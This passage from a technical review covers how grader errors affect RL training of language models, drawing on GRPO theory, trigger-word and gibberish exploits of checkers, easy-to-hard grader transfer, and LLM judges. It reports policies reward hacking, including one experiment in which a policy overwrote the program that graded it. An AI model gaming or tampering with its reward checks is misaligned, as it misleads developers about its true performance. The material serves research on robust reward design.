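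$$\mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{correct}] - \mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{incorrect}] = \frac{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}{\sigma} = \frac{J}{\sigma}.$$

This gap measures how strongly the reward favours correct answers. *J* is 1 for a perfect grader, 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information, and −1 for one that is always wrong.

To turn the pull into a speed, Rad and colleagues reduce the policy on a single task to a choice between "correct" and "incorrect", controlled by the log-odds of success. An average GRPO step raises the log-odds by *p*(1 − *p*)*J*/σ times the learning rate η, where *p* is the success rate. A small rise in the log-odds then raises *p* by *p*(1 − *p*) times as much. Together,

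$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,\big[p(1-p)\big]^2, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{q(1-q)}, \qquad q = \text{FPR} + J\,p,$$

where *q* is the share of attempts that the grader accepts.

Everything on the right-hand side except *J* is positive, so the success rate climbs towards 100% if *J* is above zero, however poor the grader, and falls towards zero if *J* is below zero. Random grading errors change the speed of learning but not the final success rate, unless they are bad enough to flip the sign of *J*. A success rate of exactly zero stays at zero with any grader.

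Rad and colleagues tested this on Python programming problems. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 10,239 problems using GRPO in groups of eight, and randomly flipped the unit tests' verdicts. The base policy solved about 12.8% of 594 held-out problems. The table gives averages over five runs of 1,410 steps.

| *J* | True positive rate | False positive rate | Accuracy after training |
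|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 50% | 60% | 0.2% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 70% | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 0% | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 90% | 20% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 20.8% |

The change of direction at *J* = 0 is sharp. Training with a grader only slightly worse than a coin flip destroyed nearly all of the policy's ability. The runs were too short to show whether policies trained with noisy graders would eventually have matched the one trained with a perfect grader. Theory predicts that they wouldn't if the training objective penalized drift from the base policy, because the success rate would then settle at a level that depends on *J*.

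The two rows with *J* = 0.3 differ because false positives increase σ. At a success rate of 12.8%, the pull is 1.56 for the grader that misses most successes and 0.68 for the one that accepts most failures. (Rad and colleagues link the result to their late-stage convergence rates, but those favour the grader that did worse.)

### What random errors cost when success is rare

Under the formula, the success rate rises about 4,000 times more slowly when it is 0.1% than when it is 50%, even with a perfect grader. Grading errors slow it further, and the table shows by what factor for three graders with random errors.

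| Success rate | TPR 50%, FPR 5% | TPR 50%, FPR 0% | TPR 100%, FPR 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 10% | 2.2 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 1% | 5.1 | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| 0.1% | 15.4 | 1.4 | 7.3 |

The first grader is the one from the worked example on precision, where ten of every eleven rewards went to failures. Its *J* is 0.45, so under this theory the policy still improves, but about 5 times more slowly than with a perfect grader when the success rate is 1% and 15 times more slowly when it is 0.1%.

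The success rate determines which grading error slows learning more. When half of all attempts succeed, missing half of the successes slows learning far more than a 5% false positive rate does. When one attempt in a thousand succeeds, missing half of the successes slows learning by a factor of only 1.4, and false positives account for most of the slowdown. If successes are rare, a perfect grader gives almost every attempt a zero, so σ is tiny and dividing by it greatly magnifies each success. A 5% false positive rate keeps σ from falling much below 0.22, which limits this magnification. A team that expects rare success is therefore better off with a strict threshold, even though its grader will miss some correct attempts.

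These factors assume very large groups. In groups of eight at a 0.1% success rate, the noisy grader's average pull is only about 2.4 times weaker than the perfect grader's, because a perfect grader gives no signal in 99.2% of groups. The grading errors mainly add noise, since the noisy grader rewards about 100 failures for each success it rewards. These wrong rewards cancel out on average because they fall evenly on every kind of failure, but that can take a great many groups.

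### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

That cancellation depends on the errors being random. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines a random error as one that depends only on whether the attempt is correct. A systematic error also depends on something else about the attempt, such as its format or a particular word. Systematic errors are the only kind a policy can learn to produce.

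They trained two language models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, to add and subtract decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Each training run lasted 500 steps and used a variant of GRPO, with a different error planted in an exact checker.

| Checker | Qwen accuracy | OLMo accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Exact | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
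| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random false positives did little harm even at a 50% rate, but false positives triggered by a single word made the policy much worse. Qwen solved 86.2% of problems within 16 attempts before training with the "python" checker and only 4.0% afterward, so the training had removed successes that the base policy could already produce.

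The policy learned to use the word along with the style that goes with it, writing some Python-like code and then making up its output. "Certainly" did less harm because it goes with ordinary worked solutions. The policy opened with "Certainly", continued with mostly sound arithmetic, and stopped improving once every attempt earned full reward.

To predict which triggers are dangerous, Egashira and colleagues measured what they call conditional advantage:

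$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y)$$

Here *S*ₜ is the set of attempts that contain trigger *t*, and *A*\* is the advantage that the exact checker would have given. A positive value means that attempts with the trigger are better than average. They then trained OLMo with 51 different three-word triggers, one per run. Four of them show the pattern:

| Trigger | Share of attempts before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
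|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

The last two triggers accompanied equally bad attempts, but one was about twice as common as the other at the start. The more common trigger became dominant, and the policy ended up repeating its instructions instead of answering. The rarer one disappeared because correct answers were common enough to outcompete it.

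The error rate at the start of training predicted the outcome poorly. When Egashira and colleagues accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer, they halved the range of wrong answers that could pass, yet the policy did worse. This is likely because the one-sided reward taught it to overestimate or underestimate.

Systematic false negatives did much less harm. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo learned to fool the language detector by inserting repetitive English words. Both then learned arithmetic.

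### Why a common wrong style beats a rare right answer

All of these policies solved at least 12% of their tasks before training, so none of the experiments covers rare success directly. The theory can be extended to it, though. Rad and colleagues also analyse a policy that chooses among many kinds of attempt. In that version, an average GRPO step changes the log-weight of kind *i* in proportion to

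$$f_i\,(a_i - \bar{a}),$$

where *f*ᵢ is how often the policy produces that kind, *a*ᵢ is how often the grader accepts it, and *ā* is the average acceptance rate. The frequency matters because the policy has to sample an attempt before the optimizer can reinforce it.

Suppose that 0.1% of attempts are correct, that another 5% share a wrong but convincing style, and that the grader accepts both groups and rejects everything else. Since *a* is 1 for both, training reinforces the style 50 times as strongly as the correct answers. The style also starts out 50 times as common, and this ratio can only grow, because the more common group always gets more reinforcement. The success rate can therefore never rise above 1 in 51, or about 2%. Rad and colleagues proved that GRPO tends to concentrate on whichever correct method was most common at the start. When the grader can't tell the style from a correct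 answer, GRPO favors the style for the same reason.

This grader has a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of 5%, so its *J* is 0.95. If its errors were random, it would match the grader in the last column of the earlier table, and the policy would still learn the task, but 7.3 times more slowly. With the same error rates but a different pattern of errors, the policy never gets past 2%. As the style spreads, the false positive rate climbs towards 100% and *J* falls towards zero, so a value measured before training is a poor predictor of what happens later.

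The same reasoning suggests that an unreliable exploit that is harmless on an easy task may disrupt learning on a hard one. Egashira and colleagues found that when the "python" trigger worked only half the time, the policy stopped exploiting it and learned almost as well as with the exact checker, but their policies started with success rates of 16% to 21%. By the formula above, if 20% of attempts are correct and 5% use a style that the grader accepts half the time, correct answers get 11 times the push that the style gets. If only 0.1% are correct, the style gets 24 times the push that correct answers get.

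In real networks, a bad style probably has a further advantage over correct answers. The same style can earn reward on every problem, so reinforcing it on one problem makes it more likely on all the others, whereas each problem needs its own correct answer. The exact checker also does little to discourage a bad style, because it gives no signal in a group where every attempt fails.

This also limits a remedy Egashira and colleagues tried, using the exact checker on some training steps. Using it on one step in ten turned most plateaus into delays, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it on every second step. At a success rate of 0.1%, 99.6% of their groups of four would fail entirely, so the exact checker would rarely counteract the planted errors.

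A grader's mistakes matter only if they fall on attempts the policy already makes, which gives a weak policy some protection. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions, never wrote "python" in the arithmetic task, and it learned as if the checker were exact.

### Errors that nobody planted

Even simple grading programs can make systematic errors. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) tested four mathematics checkers on integer answers that were off by one. Three rejected all of them. The fourth rejected them all when the right answer was below 10,000 and accepted them all from 10,000 upwards, because it allowed a relative error of 0.01%. Its false positive rate averaged 16%, but the errors follow a rule that a policy could learn. Xin didn't train a policy with this checker, so it is unknown whether one would learn the rule.

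Another problem with learned graders is that training moves the policy away from the attempts they learned from. Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal*, using a puzzle in which the policy receives five numbers and must write a sequence containing 2*x* + 5 for each of them, in order. They trained a grader on the base policy's labelled attempts, then trained the policy against it. The grader was accurate on the base policy's attempts but much less accurate on the trained policy's.

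The drop was worst when the base policy's attempts were all alike. Such attempts are easy to grade, but a grader trained on them learns little about other kinds of attempts. In that case, imitating correct attempts worked better than reinforcement learning. Penalizing drift from the base policy didn't prevent the problem. Collecting more labelled attempts as the task got longer helped, though these still came from the base policy. VICE, the robot method that keeps adding the policy's new states as negative examples, deals with the shift more directly.

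Setlur and colleagues also proved a bound that shows how rare success makes this approach expensive. The trained policy falls short of the best policy near the base policy by at most an amount proportional to

$$\frac{1}{c}\cdot\frac{H \log|\mathcal{R}|}{n},$$

where *n* is the number of labelled attempts, *H* is the maximum length of an attempt, |𝓡| is the number of candidate graders, and *c* is the chance that the base policy does clearly better than its own average. For a Llama model on competition mathematics, they estimated *c* at about a quarter of the success rate. If that held at a success rate of 0.1%, the same guarantee would take 600 times as many labelled attempts as at 60%.

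Better accuracy on a fixed test set doesn't solve the problem either. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems with an answer key. A rule-based checker compared each answer with the key, and a small language model rechecked the answers that the rules rejected. Fine-tuning this small model raised its true positive rate on those answers from 49% to 62% and its precision from 68% to 73%.

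The fine-tuned grader made a worse reward than the grader that hadn't been fine-tuned. After about 450 steps, the training reward rose sharply while the true success rate fell, because the policy had learned to output a lone "{" or a long string of gibberish, which the fine-tuned grader accepted. The policy's best average score on six benchmarks was 55.6% with the fine-tuned grader, 57.3% with the grader that hadn't been fine-tuned, and 55.0% with the rules alone. On a second set of problems, the fine-tuned grader did worse than the rules alone (55.5% compared with 58.7%).

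Huang and colleagues then tested a range of graders with 13 kinds of nonsense answer. The fine-tuned grader accepted lone symbols as correct 29.5% of the time, but the original grader also accepted them 23.6% of the time, even though no policy had exploited it. They suspect their policy wasn't strong enough to find the weakness. If a grader isn't exploited during one training run, that is therefore only limited evidence that it is safe.

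The most robust grader, xVerify-3B, gives a verdict directly instead of writing out its reasoning. Lone symbols fooled it 0.2% of the time, and in training its rewards stayed within 0.4 percentage points of the true success rate. It may be more robust because written reasoning gives an attempt more opportunity to mislead the grader. All of these graders could see the correct answer, which makes grading much easier.

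### How general the pattern is

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of grading errors and similarly concluded that the kind of mistake a grader makes affects training more than the number of mistakes. Random mistakes usually just slow training, but training stalls or collapses when the policy can learn to produce wrong answers that the grader accepts. For example, when Zhao and colleagues used a language model as the judge, 94% of the policy's outputs ended up containing only the words "Thought Process:".

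Systematic errors that the policy can't exploit do less harm. In one study, flawed unit tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points, but accuracy on new problems hardly changed.

The formula for random errors has exceptions. Lv and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they flipped 30% of the rewards, even though *J* was still 0.4. Completely random rewards have a *J* of zero, yet they raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a standard test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Other model families gained little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause, but one suggestion is that the Qwen model had already seen the test problems.

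Gupta and Joshi also describe experiments by Wu and Tang in which the policy could overwrite the program that graded it. Its first attempts failed and it stopped trying for a while, but later it tried again and succeeded. This happened most readily when legitimate reward was scarce.

The evidence is still narrow. Of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Rad and colleagues' theory also has no counterpart for errors that a policy can exploit.

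Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring a grader's error rates on the policy's own attempts at both the start and the end of training. When success is rare, the false positive rate is easy to measure, because nearly every attempt fails and the share the grader accepts is roughly that rate. The true positive rate is much harder to measure because that takes many correct attempts. If the acceptance rate rises during training, someone has to look at the accepted attempts, because the rate can rise both when the policy starts to succeed and when it finds an exploit.

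## Mathematics: graders trained on easy problems and used on hard ones

A policy that fails almost every hard problem may still solve plenty of easy ones, and those solutions can serve as positive examples for training a grader. The grader could then score attempts at hard problems. This works only if correct solutions have much the same features at both levels.

Easy problems also give cleaner labels. For *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), experts checked solutions that had reached the right final answer. They found a flawed step in 3.5% of solutions to grade-school word problems (the GSM8K data set), 18.8% for competition problems (MATH) and 51.8% for Olympiad-level problems (Omni-MATH). If a team labelled Olympiad solutions by their final answers alone, about half of its positive examples would contain an error.

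### Three graders trained on levels 1 to 3

*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) framed the idea of training graders on easy problems and using them on hard ones. Its experiment used MATH, whose 12,500 problems are rated from 1 to 5 for difficulty. The training data included worked solutions and answers for levels 1 to 3, but only the questions for levels 4 and 5. The policy and the graders all started from Llemma, an open language model for mathematics with 7 or 34 billion parameters. The worked solutions came from PRM800K, where GPT-4 wrote the solutions and people labelled each step, and from MetaMath, where ChatGPT wrote them and the step labels were automatic.

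For the outcome reward model, Sun and colleagues sampled 32 attempts at each easy problem and labelled them by final answer. They kept the ratio of correct to incorrect attempts between 1:3 and 3:1, so a problem that the policy never solved contributed nothing. They trained the process reward model on step labels and a combined model on both kinds of label. The table gives the accuracy of the smaller versions on test sets where guessing scores 50%.

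| Grader | Accuracy on single steps | Accuracy on whole solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 64.3% | 71.7% |
| Process | 80.4% | 63.5% |
| Combined | 79.8% | 74.4% |

The outcome model's predictions agreed more closely with the process model's than with the final-answer labels it was trained on. It had apparently learned to detect bad steps, which is easier than working out the answer. This helps explain why an outcome model might transfer from easy problems to hard ones, since algebra mistakes look similar in both.

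Even the combined model is too inaccurate to pick out rare successes. If it made errors equally often on correct and incorrect solutions, its precision would be about 29% for a policy that solves 12% of problems and about 3% for one that solves 1%.

### Choosing among many attempts

Sun and colleagues first used the graders to choose among many attempts at the same problem. Their best method was weighted voting, in which each candidate answer *a* gets the total score of the attempts that reached it:

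$$\text{score}(a) = \sum_{i:\,\text{answer}_i = a} r_i$$

In one level 5 problem, a robot takes 2.5 hours to travel a kilometre and 90 seconds to travel the length of a hallway. The policy answered 36 metres in 139 attempts and the correct 10 metres in 99, so majority voting would choose 36. But the attempts that reached 36 had a total score of only 11.3, because most of them mixed up hours and seconds, while those that reached 10 had a total of 23.7.

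The larger policy reached 52.5% accuracy on the 500 test problems when a grader helped choose among 1,024 attempts. Majority voting over 256 attempts reached at most 46.0%, though the extra attempts may explain part of that difference.

Weighted voting beat majority voting by a larger margin on harder problems, and Sun and colleagues concluded that graders transfer from easy to hard better than policies do. That doesn't quite follow, because majority voting is wrong more often on hard problems, which gives even a mediocre grader more mistakes to correct. The policies also transferred well. On levels 4 and 5, the smaller policy solved 12.2% of problems after imitating only the easy PRM800K solutions and 9.9% after imitating solutions from all levels. With MetaMath, the figures were 14.9% and 13.7%.

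### Training against the grader

Sun and colleagues then used the process reward model in reinforcement learning, mainly with PPO, an algorithm that compares each attempt with a learned prediction of its reward instead of with the other attempts in a group. The table shows the share of test problems the smaller policy solved.

| Starting data and further training | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 |
|---|---|---|
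| PRM800K, no further training | 28.2% | 12.2% |
| Easy questions, answer key | 42.0% | 14.1% |
| All questions, answer key for all | 42.0% | 10.7% |
| All questions, grader, answer key for easy ones | 45.4% | 14.9% |
| MetaMath, no further training | 44.1% | 14.9% |
| Easy questions, answer key | 50.8% | 15.3% |
| All questions, answer key for all | 50.8% | 13.4% |
| All questions, grader, answer key for easy ones | 53.8% | 16.0% |

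The grader gave the best result in both halves of the table, better even than an answer key covering every question. This is encouraging for the proposal, but the gains on hard problems are small. Judging from the published percentages, the test had 238 easy problems and 262 hard ones. With PRM800K, reinforcement learning against the grader let the policy solve 48 more problems, of which 41 were easy. In each half of the table, the policy solved only two more hard problems with the grader and the hard questions than it did when trained on easy questions and their answers alone, a difference that could easily be chance.

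The choice of algorithm also mattered. Sun and colleagues tried iterative DPO, which repeatedly samples pairs of attempts and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one. Starting from MetaMath and training on easy questions alone, it reached 16.0% on hard problems, matching the best PPO result. Adding the hard questions to training lowered accuracy to 10.7%, below the starting point.

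The policy already solved 12% to 15% of the hard problems, so this isn't a case of near-zero success. If it had a 12% chance of solving each problem, about 65% of groups of eight attempts would contain at least one success. The average includes many level 5 problems that the policy failed in every attempt, but Sun and colleagues don't report whether training against the grader led it to solve any of them.

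Their programming experiment comes closer. They trained an outcome reward model on introductory problems from the APPS data set, then used it to choose one of 16 programs for each test problem. In the table, a program counts as correct only if it passes every test.

| Policy size and problem type | One attempt correct | Any of 16 correct | Grader's choice correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, introductory | 11.0% | 39.0% | 19.0% |
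| 7B, interview | 1.6% | 9.3% | 5.0% |
| 7B, competition | 0.0% | 6.0% | 3.0% |
| 34B, introductory | 19.0% | 44.0% | 30.0% |
| 34B, interview | 5.3% | 18.3% | 10.7% |
| 34B, competition | 2.0% | 8.0% | 3.0% |

With the smaller model, the grader chose a correct program for about half of the problems that had one among the candidates, and this share barely changed with difficulty. The interview row is probably the paper's best evidence for rare success, because it covers 300 problems with a success rate of 1.6%. The competition rows have only three correct choices each. Sun and colleagues didn't train a policy against this grader, which would have let the policy search for the grader's mistakes.

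### Does training on easy data carry over in general?

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, studied models that answer questions, not graders. They compared models trained on easy questions, models trained on hard ones and models with no extra training, and tested all of them on hard questions. Their measure is the share of the benefit of hard training that easy training recovers:

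$$\frac{\text{easy} - \text{untrained}}{\text{hard} - \text{untrained}}$$

Hase and colleagues found that training on easy data usually recovers 70% to 100% of the improvement on hard problems that comes from training on hard data. For example, if accuracy is 40% without training, 50% after training on hard data and 48% after training on easy data, easy data recovers 80% of the improvement. Their tests covered science questions, general knowledge and arithmetic, and one went from training on problems with two or three steps to testing on problems with six to eleven. Recovery showed signs of declining when the difference in difficulty was large. Easy data could work better than hard data when hard labels cost more or contained more errors, which is usually the case when success is rare.

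Some of their models worked much like graders. For these, they trained a small classifier to score each candidate answer from a language model's internal representation of the question and answer joined together, then picked the answer with the highest score. But the candidate answers came with the question, so a correct one was always available.

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) reported less optimistic results in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*. They estimated each question's difficulty from the results of thousands of language models, using a formula from educational testing in which a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty β correctly with probability 1/(1 + *e*^−(θ−β)). They split each of six data sets into ten difficulty levels, trained on one level and tested on the others. Transfer was strongest between neighbouring levels and weakened as the gap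 grew, sometimes so much that the trained model did worse than the untrained one.

Human measures of difficulty, such as school grade, mostly correlated only weakly with these estimates, so many of the "hard" questions in earlier experiments may have been easy for the models. However, Kordi and colleagues had only about 130 training questions per level for GSM8K and MATH, and their models had already been through instruction training, so there may have been little left to gain. Their result is a good reason to distrust transfer across a wide gap in difficulty, but it doesn't directly test graders.

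### Stronger graders and wider gaps

In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) trained graders to write out a check of each solution before giving a verdict. A language model that could see a reference solution wrote the training checks, and the team kept only those that reached the right verdict. Using a grader trained only on grade-school problems to choose the best of 32 attempts raised accuracy on 500 MATH problems from 28% to 44.6%.

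They also trained graders on lists of two to four words and tested them on lists of five or six. The policy had to sort the words or join their last letters. Using the grader to choose answers raised average accuracy from 5% to 45.3%, nearly as high as with a perfect checker. The graders transferred well despite the policy's low success rate, but longer lists only require more of the same steps.

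Olympiad problems often need different steps, and results are worse on them. Zheng and colleagues tested whether graders could find the first error in a solution or confirm that it had none. The table shows the harmonic mean of each grader's accuracy on solutions with errors and on solutions without them. The figures come from *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025) and *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025).

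| Grader | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-7B | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained on PRM800K | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
| o1-mini, prompted to check each step | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 |

The third of these graders learned from human step labels on MATH problems. Its score fell 18 points from MATH to Omni-MATH, while the score of o1-mini, a general reasoning model from OpenAI, fell 6.5. These drops don't measure how well judges still recognize correct answers on problems they mostly fail. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework* also reports that a small grader trained only on MATH beat a comparable one on both Olympiad sets. The paper calls this strong generalization from easy to hard, but the grader only matched Skywork-PRM-7B, which scored in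 the low twenties on those sets.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a much wider gap in difficulty between training and use. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, on statements about which of two numbers is larger. They then used the probe, along with methods that use no labels, to judge solutions to word problems. When the prompt indicated that a character agreed with a solution, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 points. Extra punctuation usually lowered it by less than 5 points. A policy could learn to trigger systematic errors like those caused by the character's approval.

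The later experiments confirm that graders trained on easy problems can grade harder ones, especially when the grader is strong and the gap in difficulty is modest. But none of them trained a policy against such a grader, so they don't show that one can teach a policy to solve problems the policy almost never gets right.

### From easily checked answers to hard-to-check ones

Like most mathematics reward models, AceMath-7B-RM was trained on problems whose answers a program can check. Tao and colleagues measured its error rates on hard-to-check answers, which provides another test of transfer. The model accepted most of the correct answers but also many wrong ones. At its strictest threshold, it accepted fewer correct answers and more wrong ones than the best rule-based checker, which accepted 68.4% of the correct answers and none of the wrong ones.

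Their hybrid reward, HERO, combines the two. If *r* is the reward model's score, and the minimum and maximum are taken over attempts with the same verdict from the checker, the reward is

$$\hat r = \begin{cases} -\alpha + 2\alpha\,\dfrac{r - r_{\min}}{r_{\max} - r_{\min}} & \text{if the checker rejects} \\[2ex] 1-\beta + 2\beta\,\dfrac{r - r_{\min}}{r_{\max} - r_{\min}} & \text{if the checker accepts} \end{cases}$$

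When α and β are both 0.05, rejected attempts score between −0.05 and 0.05 and accepted ones between 0.95 and 1.05. The reward model therefore can never raise a rejected attempt's score above an accepted one's.

This protection disappears when the checker rejects every answer in a group. The formula then only shifts and rescales the reward model's scores, and GRPO's normalization undoes both, so the policy gets the same advantages as it would from the reward model alone. For a policy that almost never succeeds, training on the hybrid is therefore nearly the same as training on the reward model.

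Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 2,000 problems of each type and on a mixture. The table gives average accuracy on two tests with hard-to-check answers. The model averaged 47.1% on them before training.

| Training problems | Reward model only | Checker only | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easily checked | 54.6% | 57.1% | 66.3% |
| Hard to check | 53.7% | 54.2% | 56.5% |
| Mixture | 54.0% | 58.9% | 64.1% |

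Training on easily checked problems improved performance on hard-to-check answers the most. When the training problems were hard to check, the checker rarely accepted anything, and the hybrid's lead over the reward model shrank from 11.7 points to 2.8, as the algebra would suggest. With a weaker model, OctoThinker-8B, the hybrid led the reward model by just under 4 points on either type of training problem.

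Tao and colleagues found that ranking rejected attempts helped more than ranking accepted ones. On one hard-to-check test, accuracy rose from 62.2% to 68.4% when they added the reward model's scores only to rejected attempts, to 65.2% when they added them only to accepted attempts, and to 73.2% when they added them to both. A reward model ten times as large brought no clear improvement.

When an answer key exists, a strong language model can compare answers against it. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) reports that one such grader, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the true labels 95% of the time, and that a strong grader mattered most in training when the answers were hard to check by rule. This method handles awkward answer formats, but it doesn't help with problems that have no key.

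### Steps that easy problems never contain

Many hard problems are hard because they require an idea that no easy problem uses. For example, a grader trained on school algebra has had no examples of correct proofs by infinite descent, and might reject one because it is unfamiliar. The policy's rare successes are the attempts most likely to contain unfamiliar steps, while its failures may contain many familiar ones. The grader could therefore be least accurate on the successes, where accuracy matters most.

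The best reply is that the grader starts as a language model already trained on a great deal of advanced mathematics, and the easy examples mainly teach it to report whether a solution is correct, not mathematics itself. Hase and colleagues similarly propose that easy data draws out knowledge the model already has, whatever the difficulty of the question. Recognizing a good step is also easier than inventing it, as Razin and colleagues showed with Hamiltonian cycles.

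If this is right, transfer should depend heavily on the underlying model, and there is some evidence that it does. When Canavan and colleagues used their number-comparison probe to detect malicious computer commands, its AUC was 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model and 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one. The strong results of o1-mini are also consistent with this explanation. But o1-mini can probably solve many of the problems it was checking, so the reply is weakest for problems that no available model can solve.

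It also doesn't deal with the length of solutions. Suppose a process grader wrongly rejects 2% of correct steps, and rejects a whole solution if it rejects any step. If the errors are independent, it accepts a correct five-step solution 90% of the time and a correct twenty-step solution only 67% of the time, even if every step is of a familiar kind.

A team also can't rely on the grader's confidence to show when a problem is too hard for it. Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer, and the methods they tested were about as confident on the opinions as on the mathematics. A team that trains its grader on easy problems therefore needs some labelled attempts at hard ones, including correct attempts, to check whether the training transferred.

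## Language models as judges of problems they mostly fail

A team can also use a general language model to judge whether an attempt is correct, without collecting data to train a grader. The model has already been trained on a lot of mathematics, so it may not need any positive examples from the policy. But the judge may also be unable to solve problems that the policy almost never solves.

A language model might be able to judge solutions to problems it mostly fails, since checking a Hamiltonian cycle is easy even for someone who could never find one. But most mathematical answers have no such quick test. *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* reports that language models were often less accurate at judging solutions than at solving the same tasks, in multiple-choice reasoning, programming and multi-step problems.

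### Fifteen models judging one another

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied how judging depends on problem difficulty. They used each of 15 language models, from small open ones with 2 billion parameters to GPT-4o, as both a solver and a judge. The 4,444 problems came from 12 benchmarks in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning. Each model attempted each problem 64 times. They measured a problem's difficulty by the average success rate across all 15 models, so a hard problem is one that language models in general mostly fail.

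Each judge then saw eight attempts per problem from each model, half of them correct where possible. It had no access to the right answer, and it wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

Zhou and colleagues sorted the problems into four groups by difficulty. As the problems got harder, the judges became less likely to accept correct answers, but their rejection of wrong answers showed no clear trend. This pattern held across model families and in all three subjects. In mathematics, it also held for a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, and for two other wordings of the judge's instructions.

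When success is rare and a judge's errors are random, missed successes do less harm than rewarded failures. These errors have a cause that makes them systematic, so that comparison may not apply to them.

### Judges that solve the problem first

In one of the hard problems, Alice and Bob each have a bag of five balls, one in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball into Bob's bag, Bob then moves a random ball back, and the task is to find the chance that the two bags end up with the same contents. The 15 models got this right 7.5% of the time on average. After Alice's move, Bob's bag holds six balls, two of them the same colour, and the bags match only if he moves one of those two, so the answer is 1/3.

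Qwen2.5-3B, one of the smallest models, produced that answer. GPT-4o, as the judge, also counted two working choices out of six, but then calculated the answer as 1/5 and rejected the attempt.

Zhou and colleagues used another language model to search GPT-4o's explanations for mistakes like this. On hard problems, 39.1% of GPT-4o's rejections of correct answers contained a mistake in its own solution. Some of the remaining rejections may have been justified, because the study counts an attempt as correct if its final answer is right, even when a step is flawed.

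A simplified judge shows why this kind of error is dangerous in training. Suppose the judge solves the problem itself and accepts an attempt only if the two answers match. It finds the right answer with probability *s*. When the judge and the policy are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer with probability *m*. Then

$$\text{TPR} = s, \qquad \text{FPR} = (1-s)\,m, \qquad J = s - (1-s)\,m.$$

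As before, training raises the success rate only if *J* is positive. On a multiple-choice question with *n* options and evenly spread wrong answers, *m* is 1/(*n* − 1), and *J* is positive only if *s* is above 1/*n*, which means the judge has to do better than guessing.

Zhou and colleagues found that some real judges did worse than chance on hard logical reasoning problems, some with only three options. They explain this the same way. If a problem has three options and the judge always picks a wrong one, it rejects every correct attempt and accepts half of the incorrect ones. That gives a *J* of −0.5, and a policy trained on such verdicts would learn to avoid the right answer.

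Problems with open answers are safer on average, because there are so many ways to be wrong. But on some of them, the judge and the policy tend to make the same mistake. If the judge solves such a problem 10% of the time, and shares the policy's wrong answer in 40% of the cases where both are wrong, *J* is −0.26. GRPO compares attempts at the same problem, so a judge with decent average accuracy can still teach the policy wrong answers to the problems where they share a mistake. Zhou and colleagues found that the rate of accepting correct answers varied more from problem to problem when the problems were hard.

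### Stronger judges and stronger policies

Using a better judge helped very little on hard problems. Zhou and colleagues scored each judge by balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on correct attempts and its accuracy on incorrect ones, so guessing scores 50%. On problems of medium difficulty, balanced accuracy rose steadily with the judge's ability to solve problems. On mathematics problems with an average success rate of 10% to 30%, it levelled off at about 65%.

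A balanced accuracy of 65% means a *J* of 0.3, but precision also depends on how the errors are split between false positives and false negatives. If a policy solves 1% of its problems, a judge with a true positive rate of 65% and a false positive rate of 35% would have a precision of about 2%. A judge that accepted 30% of correct attempts and no incorrect ones would have the same balanced accuracy but perfect precision.

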